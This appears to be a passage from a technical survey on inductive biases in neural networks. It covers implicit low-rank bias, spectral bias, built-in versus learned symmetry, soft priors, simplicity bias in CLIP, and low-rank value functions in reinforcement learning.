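At time 1, the network is very close to the best rank-one approximation of the target, although the loss has no term for rank. The bias toward low rank comes from multiplying two matrices. If gradient flow trains a single matrix from the same start, all the nonzero singular values reach half their targets at about the same time, near t = 0.69.

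The derivation supports the sceptics in a second way. Unlike a layer with its rank fixed at 1, the unconstrained network goes through a rank-one stage and then learns the second direction because the data contain it.

### Low rank or small norm?

Researchers first tried to describe this preference as a hidden penalty on a norm, usually the nuclear norm. In 2020 Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen published a counterexample. The learner sees three entries of a 2 by 2 matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), and has to fill in x. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. The determinant is −1 for every x, so the product of the singular values is 1. As x grows, one singular value grows and the other shrinks towards zero, which brings the matrix closer to rank one in relative terms.

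Gradient flow on a product of square matrices cannot change the sign of the determinant. Suppose the determinant starts positive, as it does for half of random starts. When the network has almost fitted the three known entries, the entry that should be 0 is a small error ε, and the determinant is about xε − 1. This is positive only if x is greater than about 1/ε. As the error goes to zero, x grows without limit, and so does every norm of the matrix.

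Training in this example therefore lowers the effective rank while increasing the norm. Adding a nuclear norm penalty would keep x near 0, whereas plain gradient flow makes x enormous, so the penalty doesn't just strengthen what training already does. The three known entries don't determine which answer is right.

### Beyond linear networks

The assumption of balanced weights matters little. Tansley and colleagues cite a proof that weight decay, a common penalty on the size of the weights, shrinks any initial imbalance as e^(−2λt), where λ is the strength of the penalty.

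Nonlinearity is a much bigger obstacle. Tansley and colleagues proved a relation for balanced linear networks between the first layer's weights and the input directions that affect the output most. They also showed that this relation can fail in a ReLU network with two hidden units that computes max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) exactly. The network's first-layer weights treat all input directions alike, but when the inputs are spread evenly over the four quadrants, the average squared slope of the output is three times as large along (1, 1) as along (1, −1).

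In their 2026 overview, Balzano and colleagues describe the theory of how low rank emerges as "almost entirely limited to the setting of deep linear networks". For ordinary networks the evidence is experimental. They plot the singular values of the weight changes during training in a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and in each case a few grew while the rest hardly moved. The plots cover only the penultimate layer, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and show low rank only in the change to the weights, as with low-rank adapters.

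### Why networks learn slow functions first

A similar argument explains spectral bias. Let eᵢ be the network's error on training example i, and let gradient flow reduce half the average squared error over n examples. The chain rule gives

deᵢ/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)eⱼ, where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

and ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output at x with respect to the weights. The function K is called the neural tangent kernel. It is large when a weight change that alters the output at x also alters it at x′.

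In very wide networks with the usual scaling, K barely changes during training. This makes the equation linear, so the errors split into independent components, one for each eigenvector of the matrix with entries K(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n. A component with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), so it halves every (ln 2)/λ units of time.

It remains to connect the eigenvalues to frequency. Take inputs spread evenly around a circle and a wide two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (constants added before the ReLU). With a standard scaling, K depends only on the angle θ between two inputs:

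K(θ) = (sin θ + 2(π − θ)cos θ)/π, for θ from 0 to π.

Rotating both inputs leaves K unchanged, so its eigenvectors are the Fourier waves around the circle. Integrating K against the wave of frequency k gives the eigenvalue 2(k² + 3)/(π²(k² − 1)²) when k is even, and ½ when k is 1.

| Cycles around the circle | Eigenvalue | Time to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
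| 2 | 0.16 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 41 |
| 6 | 0.0065 | 107 |

Doubling the frequency from 2 to 4 makes learning about nine times slower. The eigenvalue is zero for odd frequencies of 3 and above, so this network never learns them. Adding bias terms lets the network learn these frequencies, but the eigenvalues still generally shrink as frequency increases.

The kernel depends on the architecture and the input encoding. Passing the inputs through sine and cosine functions first raises the eigenvalues of high frequencies, which is a common remedy for tasks that spectral bias harms. In networks of ordinary width, K also changes during training, so the table is a guide to the order of learning but not its exact speed.

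Before kernel theory explained why, experiments showed that small networks learn low frequencies first. In 2018 Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network with one input on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had larger amplitudes. Random changes to the trained weights also damaged the high-frequency components most. In 2019 Xu and colleagues found the same order for sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x, then tested image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured function frequency along the direction in which the images vary most, and separately by smoothing the labels over the space of inputs. Low frequencies converged first by both measures.

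### Does scale make built-in symmetry unnecessary?

Symmetry offers a fair test of the bitter lesson, because researchers can choose a task whose symmetry they know exactly and see whether an ordinary network catches up with one that has the symmetry built in. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) used the task of predicting how solid objects fall and collide, with 400,000 simulated scenes of 3 to 10 objects each. The network predicted the positions of every object's surface at the next moment from their positions at the previous two. The correct answer is equivariant, meaning that if the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, is rotated, shifted or reflected, the answer changes in the same way.

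Brehmer and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to all of these transformations. They used training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and tried several trade-offs between model size and training length for each budget. With practically unlimited data, the lowest loss for a budget of C operations was about 1.03/C^0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one. The equivariant model's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's across this range of budgets.

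A factor of two is a large gap here because, at an exponent of 0.268, the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. However, the budgets are idealised counts of operations. Models with the same count sometimes differed by a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant software used the hardware less efficiently. Most of the advantage could disappear if the budgets were measured in training time instead.

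The ordinary model's exponent is slightly larger, so if both formulas held indefinitely, it would overtake the other model at roughly 10²⁷ operations, 100 million times the largest budget in the study. But the confidence intervals of the exponents overlap, so the curves may never cross.

The results with limited data were closer to what the sceptics expect. Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct data by a factor of 100,000. The equivariant model had a larger lead with less data. But the ordinary transformer became equally data-efficient when they used data augmentation, randomly rotating, shifting and reflecting its training scenes, provided it made thousands of passes over the data.

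Even the ordinary transformer had a good deal of human knowledge built in. It treated the pieces of surface as an unordered set, half of its attention heads linked only pieces of the same object, and its output layer forced every object to move rigidly. The study therefore tested the value of adding one more symmetry to a network that already had several kinds of structure.

### Proteins

The sceptics' most prominent example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules they bind to. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, built rotational structure into the part that places the atoms. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced that part with a diffusion module, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. The new module has no equivariant processing and is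 instead trained on molecules in random orientations and positions.

Abramson and colleagues say they left equivariance out of AlphaFold 3 for simplicity. They had found that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only modestly, and the module's description of protein backbones was awkward to extend to other kinds of molecule. AlphaFold 3 predicts protein complexes more accurately than the earlier version for complexes, which shows that top accuracy does not require built-in equivariance. But the two also differ in their training data, main network and output method, so the result does not show that leaving equivariance out improved anything.

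*SimpleFold* (2025) goes further and predicts protein structures using only general-purpose transformer blocks. It also drops AlphaFold 2's representation of residue pairs. Its largest version, with 3 billion parameters, is competitive on standard folding tests.

### Molecular forces

Two groups published opposing results in October 2025 on predicting a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four types of network that pass messages between neighbouring atoms, using up to 34 million molecular structures. For each type, they fitted a power law relating the lowest loss to the amount of training computation.

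| Network | Treatment of rotation | Exponent | Loss left after ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | None built in | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Equivariant, using vectors | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Equivariant, using distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | Equivariant, using more detailed directional features | 0.403 | 40% |

Because the exponents differ, the gap widens as training budgets grow, which is the opposite of what the bitter lesson predicts. The networks with richer geometry also still performed better when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training in hours on identical hardware. They conclude that designers should not leave symmetry for the model to learn.

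The table supports a narrower conclusion, because three of the four networks are rotation-equivariant and their exponents still range from 0.173 to 0.403. The simplest of them has an exponent only 0.031 higher than the network without the symmetry. Most of the spread must therefore come from something other than symmetry, such as how much geometric detail a network can represent.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a soft constraint, penalising the plain network for its errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The exponent for computation did not change, and each training step needed six times as much computation. They left out ordinary transformers, which they found unstable when scaled up, so the comparison lacks the architecture that most sceptics would choose.

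Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained a transformer that received only atom types, raw coordinates and overall properties such as charge. With 1 billion parameters, its accuracy was competitive with that of a 6-million-parameter eSEN trained on the same 4 million structures with the same amount of computation. The transformer also trained and ran faster, because current hardware and software suit transformers.

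The two results are compatible. Kreiman and colleagues compared the models at only one budget, so their result cannot show which model improves faster as the budget grows. They also used a two-stage training method, which the other study did not use for its plain network. Nobody has yet measured the scaling exponents of a well-trained plain transformer and a strong equivariant network side by side on this task, and that comparison would do the most to settle the disagreement.

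### What training does not guarantee

Defenders of built-in structure reply that training favors low-rank solutions but does not guarantee them. In the two-layer network, this preference depends on small starting weights. A direction absent from the target shrinks as s₀/(1 + 2s₀t), so if its strength starts at 1 instead of 0.001, it is still 0.077 at time 6. Training also learns directions in order of strength, not importance. A network that stops training at time 1 misses the direction with σ = 1, just as a rank-one layer would, though no designer chose that cutoff.

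Networks that learn a symmetry from data can be less accurate than networks with the symmetry built in (equivariant networks) when inputs are unlike the training data. *Certified World Models* (2026) compares the two kinds at predicting how a system moves, after training on a limited range of rotations. Within that range, increasing the ordinary network from 3,800 to 337,000 parameters cut its error by a factor of at least 31 and made it more accurate than a much smaller equivariant network. Outside the range, the largest ordinary network's error was 10 to 155 times the equivariant network's. Training on rotations from the full circle closed the gap, but this requires the designer to know the symmetry and cover it in the training data.

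Augmentation works better for some symmetries than for others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. The networks learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of scale from a few altered copies of each shape. Combinations of these were harder to learn on a set of everyday objects. The networks needed many more copies to learn to ignore stretching and shearing, which change angles, and even then their accuracy stayed lower.

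A learned symmetry is usually approximate. Kreiman and colleagues rotated molecules and checked whether the predicted forces rotated with them. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. Their standard model also failed to conserve energy in simulations. They fixed this by retraining it to compute forces as the gradient of a predicted energy, which builds energy conservation into the model instead of leaving it to be learned.

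Averaging a network's outputs over rotated copies of the input makes a learned symmetry exact. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested this in a small exploratory experiment on points in a ring, labelled according to a pattern that repeats under rotation. A network trained with augmentation and averaged this way exactly matched one with the symmetry built in. A network built with rotations by the wrong angle did worse than one with no built-in symmetry. This supports the sceptics' caution when a designer has to guess the structure, as with the rank of an image task.

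### Can people inspect what training found?

An implicit bias also isn't visible in the architecture. We can see the constraint in a rank-8 layer before training starts, but we have to measure an unconstrained layer to learn whether it has come close to rank 8, and measure it again after further training.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues worked out how their transformers ignore shifts in a shape's position. In the first block, every point attends mostly to a single landmark point, and the block roughly subtracts the result from each point's own representation. The remainder depends on positions relative to the landmark, which do not change when the whole shape moves. Kreiman and colleagues found that attention between atoms in the early layers falls off roughly as the inverse square of distance. It drops away at 6 to 12 ångströms, about where designers of molecular networks usually place a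 fixed cutoff.

These findings weaken the claim that learned structure is opaque, but they rest mainly on patterns in the activations. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also trained separate networks without the connections that carry each point's representation forward, and those networks could not both ignore shifts and classify the shapes. This shows that the architecture needs those connections to learn to do both. The direct test would be to intervene on the mechanism in a trained network and see whether the symmetry breaks, which they leave to future work.

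## The case for soft priors matched to the task

An exact symmetry can be worth building into a model of molecules, but nobody knows the right rank for an image classifier in advance. Some researchers therefore reject any general rule for how much structure to build in. They argue that priors should be adjustable, so that data can override them, and that designers should check that a task has the assumed structure before relying on it. Wilson, Finzi and Benton developed methods for making priors adjustable. Damien Teney of the Idiap Research Institute and colleagues have studied how much the best prior varies between tasks.

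### Why a larger space need not cost more examples

Wilson calls hard constraints "not only unnecessary, they are arguably undesirable". This conflicts with the argument that a smaller hypothesis space needs fewer examples, which relied on a bound that grows with ln|H|. Wilson uses a version of the bound that replaces the size of the space with a preference. Before seeing any data, the designer gives each function h a weight P(h), and the weights add up to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over n independent examples, every h satisfies

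error on new inputs ≤ error on the examples + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/2n).

If a hard constraint leaves N structured functions of equal weight, each contributes ln N to the bound. A soft prior can instead share half the weight among those N functions and spread the other half over everything the constraint would exclude. Each structured function then contributes ln(2N), which is only 0.69 more, however many functions share the other half. The prior still allows unstructured functions, but they need more examples for the same guarantee because their weights are much smaller.

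Wilson tested a soft prior on three one-dimensional curve-fitting problems of varying complexity. A 15th-degree polynomial with heavier penalties on higher powers matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial at every training set size.

### How simple should the preferred function be?

Wilson recommends a single approach, a flexible model with a preference for simple functions. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, agree that this works well on average but argue that it doesn't suit every task. They replaced the ReLU with a curve defined by about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to reduce validation error. They then froze the curve and trained new networks with it.

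On standard image classification, learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU. They clearly helped when the same networks had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing a class, and the more accurate networks computed less smooth functions. Across 16 tabular datasets, the level of complexity at which accuracy peaked varied. On 22 arithmetic-like tasks, ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy, while a single activation function learned on all the tasks together reached 61.5%. Activation functions learned on one task averaged 54.0% across all 22, so a good bias can suit a family of tasks.

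The same group extended the method to transformers in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The tuned designs learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster, but many did worse than a standard transformer on other algorithmic tasks. On English text and computer code the gains were small and carried over between datasets. The models were tiny, and the group acknowledges that the effects may vanish with more data. The case for matching the prior to the task is therefore strongest for narrow tasks with abrupt or repeating patterns.

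### Penalties on singular values

The simplest kind of soft prior is a penalty. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) penalises the nuclear norm of each weight matrix. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same percentage, so 9 and 1 might become 8.1 and 0.9, which keeps their ratio the same. The nuclear norm penalty subtracts the same amount from each, so the same pair might become 8 and 0, and small singular values are eliminated first.

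Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values' shares of their sum. Unlike approximate rank, it needs no threshold. For singular values of 9 and 1, it is 1.38. In a language model with 257 million parameters, the penalty reduced the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.10%. In a model with 500 million parameters, it allowed 1.89-fold compression within a 4% loss budget, compared with 1.14-fold after ordinary weight decay. The penalty also reduced memorisation of wrong labels. With 60% of MNIST training labels replaced at random, accuracy on clean test images was up to 17.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary weight decay.

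The penalty does not guarantee any particular rank. The matrices stay dense during training, and the savings come only from truncating them afterwards. Adding the penalty while fine-tuning an already trained model also increased the loss substantially more than applying it from the start, at the same effective rank.

Designers who use ordinary weight decay may already be applying a soft low-rank prior without knowing it. If W = ABᵀ, the nuclear norm of W is at most ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) uses this inequality to explain why weight decay on the two factors pushes their product towards low rank. Attention layers contain such products, so an experiment that adds a low-rank penalty needs a comparison model trained with weight decay alone.

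### A structured path beside a free one

In their residual pathway priors, Finzi, Benton and Wilson balance a layer's structured part, A, against its free part, B, by adding ‖A‖²/2σₐ² + ‖B‖²/2σ_b² to the loss. In their experiments on physical systems, σₐ² was 100,000 and σ_b² was 1, so a weight in the free part was penalized 100,000 times as heavily as an equal weight in the structured part.

*Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* compares models with a soft symmetry prior, a hard symmetry constraint and no constraint, on tasks where the symmetry is exact, approximate or wrong. The soft model roughly matched the hard one when the symmetry was exact and the unconstrained one when it was wrong. It beat both when the symmetry was approximate, as for a double pendulum in wind.

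| Model | CIFAR-10 error | Squared error on Energy, a tabular task |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 37.6% | 0.39 |
| Soft convolution | 12.6% | 0.73 |
| Hard convolution | 12.0% | 1.34 |

The soft model gained nearly all the benefit of convolution on images. On the tabular data, where convolution has no obvious justification, the soft model's average error was still nearly twice the unconstrained network's, although the results varied widely between runs.

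The trained models also still violated the symmetry to some extent. In models of simulated robots, the relative symmetry error was 19% for a swimmer and 32% for a hopper, compared with 46% and 98% without the prior. For a four-legged robot, the prior increased the prediction error after 100 steps from 16.0% to 20.0%. Finzi and colleagues' conclusion that these priors are "a safe choice" under uncertainty is therefore too strong.

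### Rank chosen during training

A designer can also keep the low-rank form but let training determine the rank. *AdaLoRA* (2023) divides a fixed budget of rank among the updates to a model's layers during fine-tuning. On a language-inference task, it gave more rank to the feed-forward and top layers, which a uniform rank would not have allowed.

Dynamic low-rank training applies the idea to the weights. It stores each matrix as USVᵀ, updates the three factors, and drops small singular values during training. The final matrices have low rank, but the method can discard directions too early in training to tell whether they matter. In *Stabilizing the Dynamic Low-Rank Training*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this failure in an image classifier compressed by about 70%. Its test accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, was 25.9 points below the uncompressed network's.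 In its last two weight matrices, the discarded directions held over 98% of the sum of squared singular values.

Their explanation is that discarded directions affect how the retained ones should change. For a retained singular value σ and a discarded one τ, the missing correction contains the factor τ/(σ² − τ²). When τ is 1, this factor is 0.0125 if σ is 9 but about 4.8 if σ is 1.1. Cutting through a group of similar singular values therefore does much more harm than cutting at a large gap. To remedy this, they keep the strongest discarded directions in a small buffer and try them again at the next update.

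### Can a soft prior carry a guarantee?

Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, point out that data augmentation, penalties and mixed pathways usually guarantee nothing about the symmetry of the trained network. They instead measure how strongly a transformation affects each weight direction and remove the directions where the effect exceeds a cutoff b. For invariance in a linear layer, they bound the violation, relative to the layer's own sensitivity, by b√n·r + ε. Here n is the number of independent kinds of transformation, r measures the size of the group (π for rotations in a plane), and ε is the remainder from a first-order approximation.

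For shifts, this procedure produces a low-pass filter. A constant signal doesn't change when it shifts, and a slow wave changes only a little, so the filter keeps the slowest waves. In this sense, a low-frequency prior is a soft form of shift invariance.

Two other methods recover exact symmetry. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) learns how far to relax the constraint in each layer and proves convergence to an equivariant model when the data are fully symmetric. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) relaxes the constraint to make training easier, then restores it after training. The restored model is guaranteed to be equivariant, as with any hard constraint, but it cannot fit an approximate symmetry.

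### Varying simplicity in CLIP

Most experiments on adjustable simplicity use small networks, but Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, used CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained to match images with captions. They replaced the ReLU in two convolutional versions, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, with a function whose corner becomes rounder as a parameter β falls below 1. In a vision transformer, they multiplied the learned scales in the normalisation layers by a factor γₛ, and a larger factor allows a more complex function.

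To measure simplicity bias, they split images into low, middle and high frequency bands, with boundaries at 25% and 80% of the maximum frequency. They then blended one band of an image towards the same band of an image from another class, left the other bands unchanged, and added up the changes in the model's output. They divided this total by the distance between the two images in that band to get the model's sensitivity to the band. A higher ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity counted as a stronger simplicity bias.

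The table shows results for ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The figure for new test sets is the mean of CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. The attack is PGD, which follows the network's gradient in repeated small steps. Here it changes each pixel value by at most 0.03.

| β | Low-to-high ratio | New test sets | Under PGD attack | Nine common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 88.1% | 41.2% | 79.7% |
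| 0.9 | 2.01 | 88.5% | 40.7% | 79.5% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 89.5% | 28.1% | 81.3% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 89.7% | 26.6% | 78.6% |

A stronger simplicity prior came with slightly better accuracy on new test sets but much worse accuracy under direct attack. The transformer's accuracy under attack also rose as the prior weakened, from 17.3% at γₛ = 0.9 to 32.5% at γₛ = 1.5. On corrupted inputs, both ResNets did best at a middle setting, and the transformer did best at its original setting.

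The best setting also depended on the dataset. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs, the ResNets had their best average scores at β = 0.9, while the transformer did best with slightly more complexity than its original setting. The average includes images from familiar locations, and ResNet-50's score on unfamiliar ones fell from 27.4 to 27.0. Without fine-tuning, the best β raised ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.4% to 73.5%, but several other datasets showed no gain.

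The link between complexity and resistance to attack is less certain than it appears from these numbers. Chang and colleagues used attacks from a standard software library, mostly at default settings, and did not adapt them to each model. ResNet-50 kept 88.3% accuracy under BIM, but PGD, which also takes repeated gradient steps, caused far more errors within the same limit. Rounding the ReLU may also give the attacker more useful gradients, so some of the apparent robustness at β = 1 could be gradient masking. Under Pixle, which rearranges pixels without using gradients, ResNet-50 did best at β = 0.9 and the transformer at its original setting.

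Chang and colleagues also associate simplicity with robustness to transferred attacks, which an attacker prepares on one model and uses against another. But they varied only the model used to prepare the attacks, so their results don't show whether a simpler target would resist them better. Attacks prepared on the simplest models were the most effective, by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

The ratio measures input frequency, not the simplicity of the function. A linear detector that responds only to the highest input frequency is very simple, but its ratio would be zero, the score of an extremely complex model.

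### Energy is not task relevance

Researchers usually measure low rank or low frequency by energy, the share of the total squared size that a few directions or waves hold. But a component with very little energy can still decide the label. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested this on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They ranked directions in pixel space by how much the images vary along them, then trained and tested a classifier on images reduced to either the top or the bottom directions. Accuracy was 55% with the bottom directions, which held 20% of the variance, compared with 45% for the top directions, which held 90%.

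On some datasets, a direction's energy better predicts its relevance to the labels. For images without backgrounds, Balestriero and LeCun found that the leading directions, as few as 20% of the total, captured most of what the labels depend on. Backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution weakened this relationship.

The usefulness of each frequency band also depends on the data. Chang and colleagues found that ResNet-50 reached 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with low frequencies alone, compared with 70.4% with all frequencies. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, low frequencies alone gave only 4.4%. Adding the middle band raised accuracy by 12.7 points, and adding the high band raised it by another 6.8.

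The caution applies to weights as well. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) describes removing a tenth of the singular values at a time from the matrices of trained transformers. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage in every type of matrix, but in the two feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing tenths from the middle. Reinforcement learning depends on identifying the best action, and some Atari games appear to need action values of comparatively high rank.

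### Testing a prior before imposing it

These results suggest a four-step test for a designer who is considering a low-rank or low-frequency prior.

1. **Measure the spectrum on held-out data.** Compute the singular values or Fourier coefficients of the inputs, activations or outputs on examples that training did not use. Report the approximate rank at both 90% and 99%, since a large difference between the two means that many weak directions remain.
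2. **Remove components and measure the task.** Remove the strongest and the weakest components separately, and record accuracy or reward instead of reconstruction error. Removing them from a trained network shows what that network uses. Retraining without them, as Balestriero and LeCun did, shows what the task needs. A network may rely on a component that a retrained one could do without.
3. **Compare with an equally small model that lacks the structure.** A rank-8 version of a 4,096 by 4,096 layer has as many weights as a dense 256 by 256 layer. If a narrower dense network does just as well, the benefit comes from its size and not from low rank. For a frequency prior, the comparison could be a filter that removes equally many waves chosen at random.
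4. **Repeat the test under distribution shift.** Use new locations, new cameras and common corruptions, and choose the strength of the prior without looking at the final test data. In the CLIP study, the β that gave ResNet-50 its best accuracy on new CIFAR-10 test sets also cut its accuracy under shot noise, a grainy corruption, from 38.6% to 26.2%.

The fourth step matters even for a soft prior, because data can override the prior only if the training examples contradict it. If a low-frequency shortcut, such as a background colour, predicts every training label, the penalty and the data both push the network towards that shortcut. Tuning the penalty strength on similar validation data will not reveal the mistake.

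## Where low rank holds and where it does not

Photographs, tables of action values, fine-tuning updates and language-model outputs can all be approximately low rank, but for different reasons. Sometimes the task itself has low-rank structure. In other cases a designer imposed low rank to save memory, and the model's success shows only that it can work under that constraint.

### Value functions

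In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With finitely many states and actions, Q is a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each action, and the best action in a state is the column with the largest entry in that state's row.

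Value iteration computes this matrix by starting from a guess and repeatedly replacing every entry with

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

In each round, value iteration sets every entry of the Q matrix, one for each state and action, to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states. *Harnessing Structures for Value-Based Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposed structured value-based planning, which computes only some of the entries in each round.

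1. Select each state–action pair at random with probability p.
2. Apply the update to the selected pairs.
3. Fill in the remaining entries by matrix completion, using an algorithm that looks for a matrix close to the computed entries but with a small nuclear norm.

The completed matrix is the starting point for the next round. One test was to hold a pendulum upright by applying torque. With 50 angles, 50 angular speeds and 1,000 torques, Q is a 2,500 by 1,000 matrix. After ordinary value iteration, its approximate rank was 7 at a 99% threshold. The table compares three grids by the pendulum's average deviation from upright.

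| States × actions | Approximate rank (99%) | Deviation, all entries updated | Deviation, 20% updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 × 100 | 4 | 1.49° | 2.07° |
| 2,500 × 1,000 | 7 | 0.53° | 1.92° |
| 10,000 × 4,000 | 8 | 0.18° | 0.96° |

The finest grid has 1,000 times as many entries as the coarsest but only twice the rank, so the low rank probably comes from the physics of the pendulum. More generally, if rewards and dynamics vary smoothly, the approximate rank grows at most logarithmically with the number of states and actions (Sam, Chen and Yu, 2022, *Overcoming the Long Horizon Barrier for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*).

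The practical benefit is less clear. The policy computed from 20% of the entries keeps the pendulum upright, and Yang and colleagues describe it as almost the same as the optimal one, but on the middle grid its average deviation is 3.6 times as large. Using a coarser grid also saves more computation and gives a smaller deviation. Updating 20% of the middle grid takes about 500,000 updates per round and gives an average deviation of 1.92°, while updating the whole coarsest grid takes 40,000 and gives 1.49°. Updating the whole middle grid likewise gives a smaller deviation than updating 20% of the finest grid, with less than a third of the updates.

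### When a good approximation picks the wrong action

Approximate rank depends on energy, the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and most of the energy in Q may have nothing to do with choosing an action. Suppose two states have the action values (100, 101) and (50, 49), so the second action is better in the first state but worse in the second. The best rank-one approximation has rows of about (100.3, 100.7) and (49.4, 49.6). It keeps 99.996% of the energy but reverses the choice in the second state. Any rank-one matrix with positive entries puts the actions in the same order in every state, because its rows are positive multiples of one another.

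The squares of the original entries add up to 25,102. Replacing each entry with its state's average across actions reduces that sum to 25,101, so the differences between actions account for only 1. A better test would subtract each state's average and then measure the rank of the remainder. In this example, the remainder has rows (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Its rank is one, so a rank-one prior on the differences would lose nothing.

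Yang and colleagues tested whether low-rank matrices still led to good actions on four control tasks (the pendulum, a car on a hill, a sliding brick and a pole on a cart). For each task, they took the converged matrix, kept a sample of its entries, completed the rest and used the result to choose actions. These policies performed almost identically to the optimal ones.

### Atari games

An Atari game has too many possible screen images to write out its full value matrix, so Yang and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates action values from the screen, and computed its values for random batches of 32 states. With 18 possible actions, each batch gives a 32 by 18 matrix. They judged these matrices to be low-rank in 43 of 57 games.

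This is weaker evidence than the pendulum result. The rank of such a matrix cannot exceed 18, or 6 in games with only six actions. The values are also a trained network's estimates, and training may have pushed them towards low rank.

Their method for deep networks changes the DQN's training targets. It initially hides about a tenth of the action values in each batch, fills them in by matrix completion and trains the network on the completed values. The results for four games with 18 actions follow the expected pattern.

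| Game | Approximate rank (99%) | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | about 2 | Better |
| Krull | about 2 | Better |
| Alien | about 5 | Slightly better |
| Seaquest | about 10 | Slightly worse |

The method improved on DQN elsewhere, but on high-rank games it generally performed about as well as DQN, and slightly worse on roughly four of them. Raising the batch size from 32 to 128 removed the performance drop on Seaquest. These results support measuring rank before imposing low rank. They don't show that low rank caused the gains, since another way of smoothing noisy targets might have helped too.

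Ranks from different papers may not be comparable. *Uncertainty-aware Low-Rank Q-Matrix Estimation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines approximate rank by the sum of the singular values instead of the sum of their squares. For singular values of 9 and 1, the larger accounts for 90% of the sum and 98.8% of the sum of squares, so a 95% threshold gives rank 2 by the first definition and rank 1 by the second.

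Rank also depends on how the designer lays out the matrix. In *Low-rank State-action Value-function Approximation*, Rozada, Tenorio and Marques (2021) learned a rank-two factorisation of a 16 by 4 value matrix from experience. It had 40 parameters instead of 64 and reached the optimal solution in fewer episodes than ordinary Q-learning. For larger tasks, they moved some state variables from the rows to the columns, which makes the matrix closer to square and its factors smaller. They note that the choice of variables is usually arbitrary and can change the quality of the approximation.

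### Long horizons

*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (2020) proves that, with d₁ state dimensions and d₂ action dimensions, low rank can reduce the number of samples needed to reach error ε from about 1/ε^(d₁+d₂+2) to about 1/ε^(max(d₁,d₂)+2). On the pendulum, halving the error would take 16 times as many samples instead of 32. But the theorem requires a discount factor below a certain threshold, so it covers only agents that give most weight to near-term rewards.

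Sam and colleagues show that long horizons are a real obstacle. In their example there are two states and two actions, and Q has rank one at every step before the last except the first. The learner cannot sample the best action in the second state, so it has to infer the missing value from the other three:

Q(2, 2) = Q(1, 2) Q(2, 1) / Q(1, 1).

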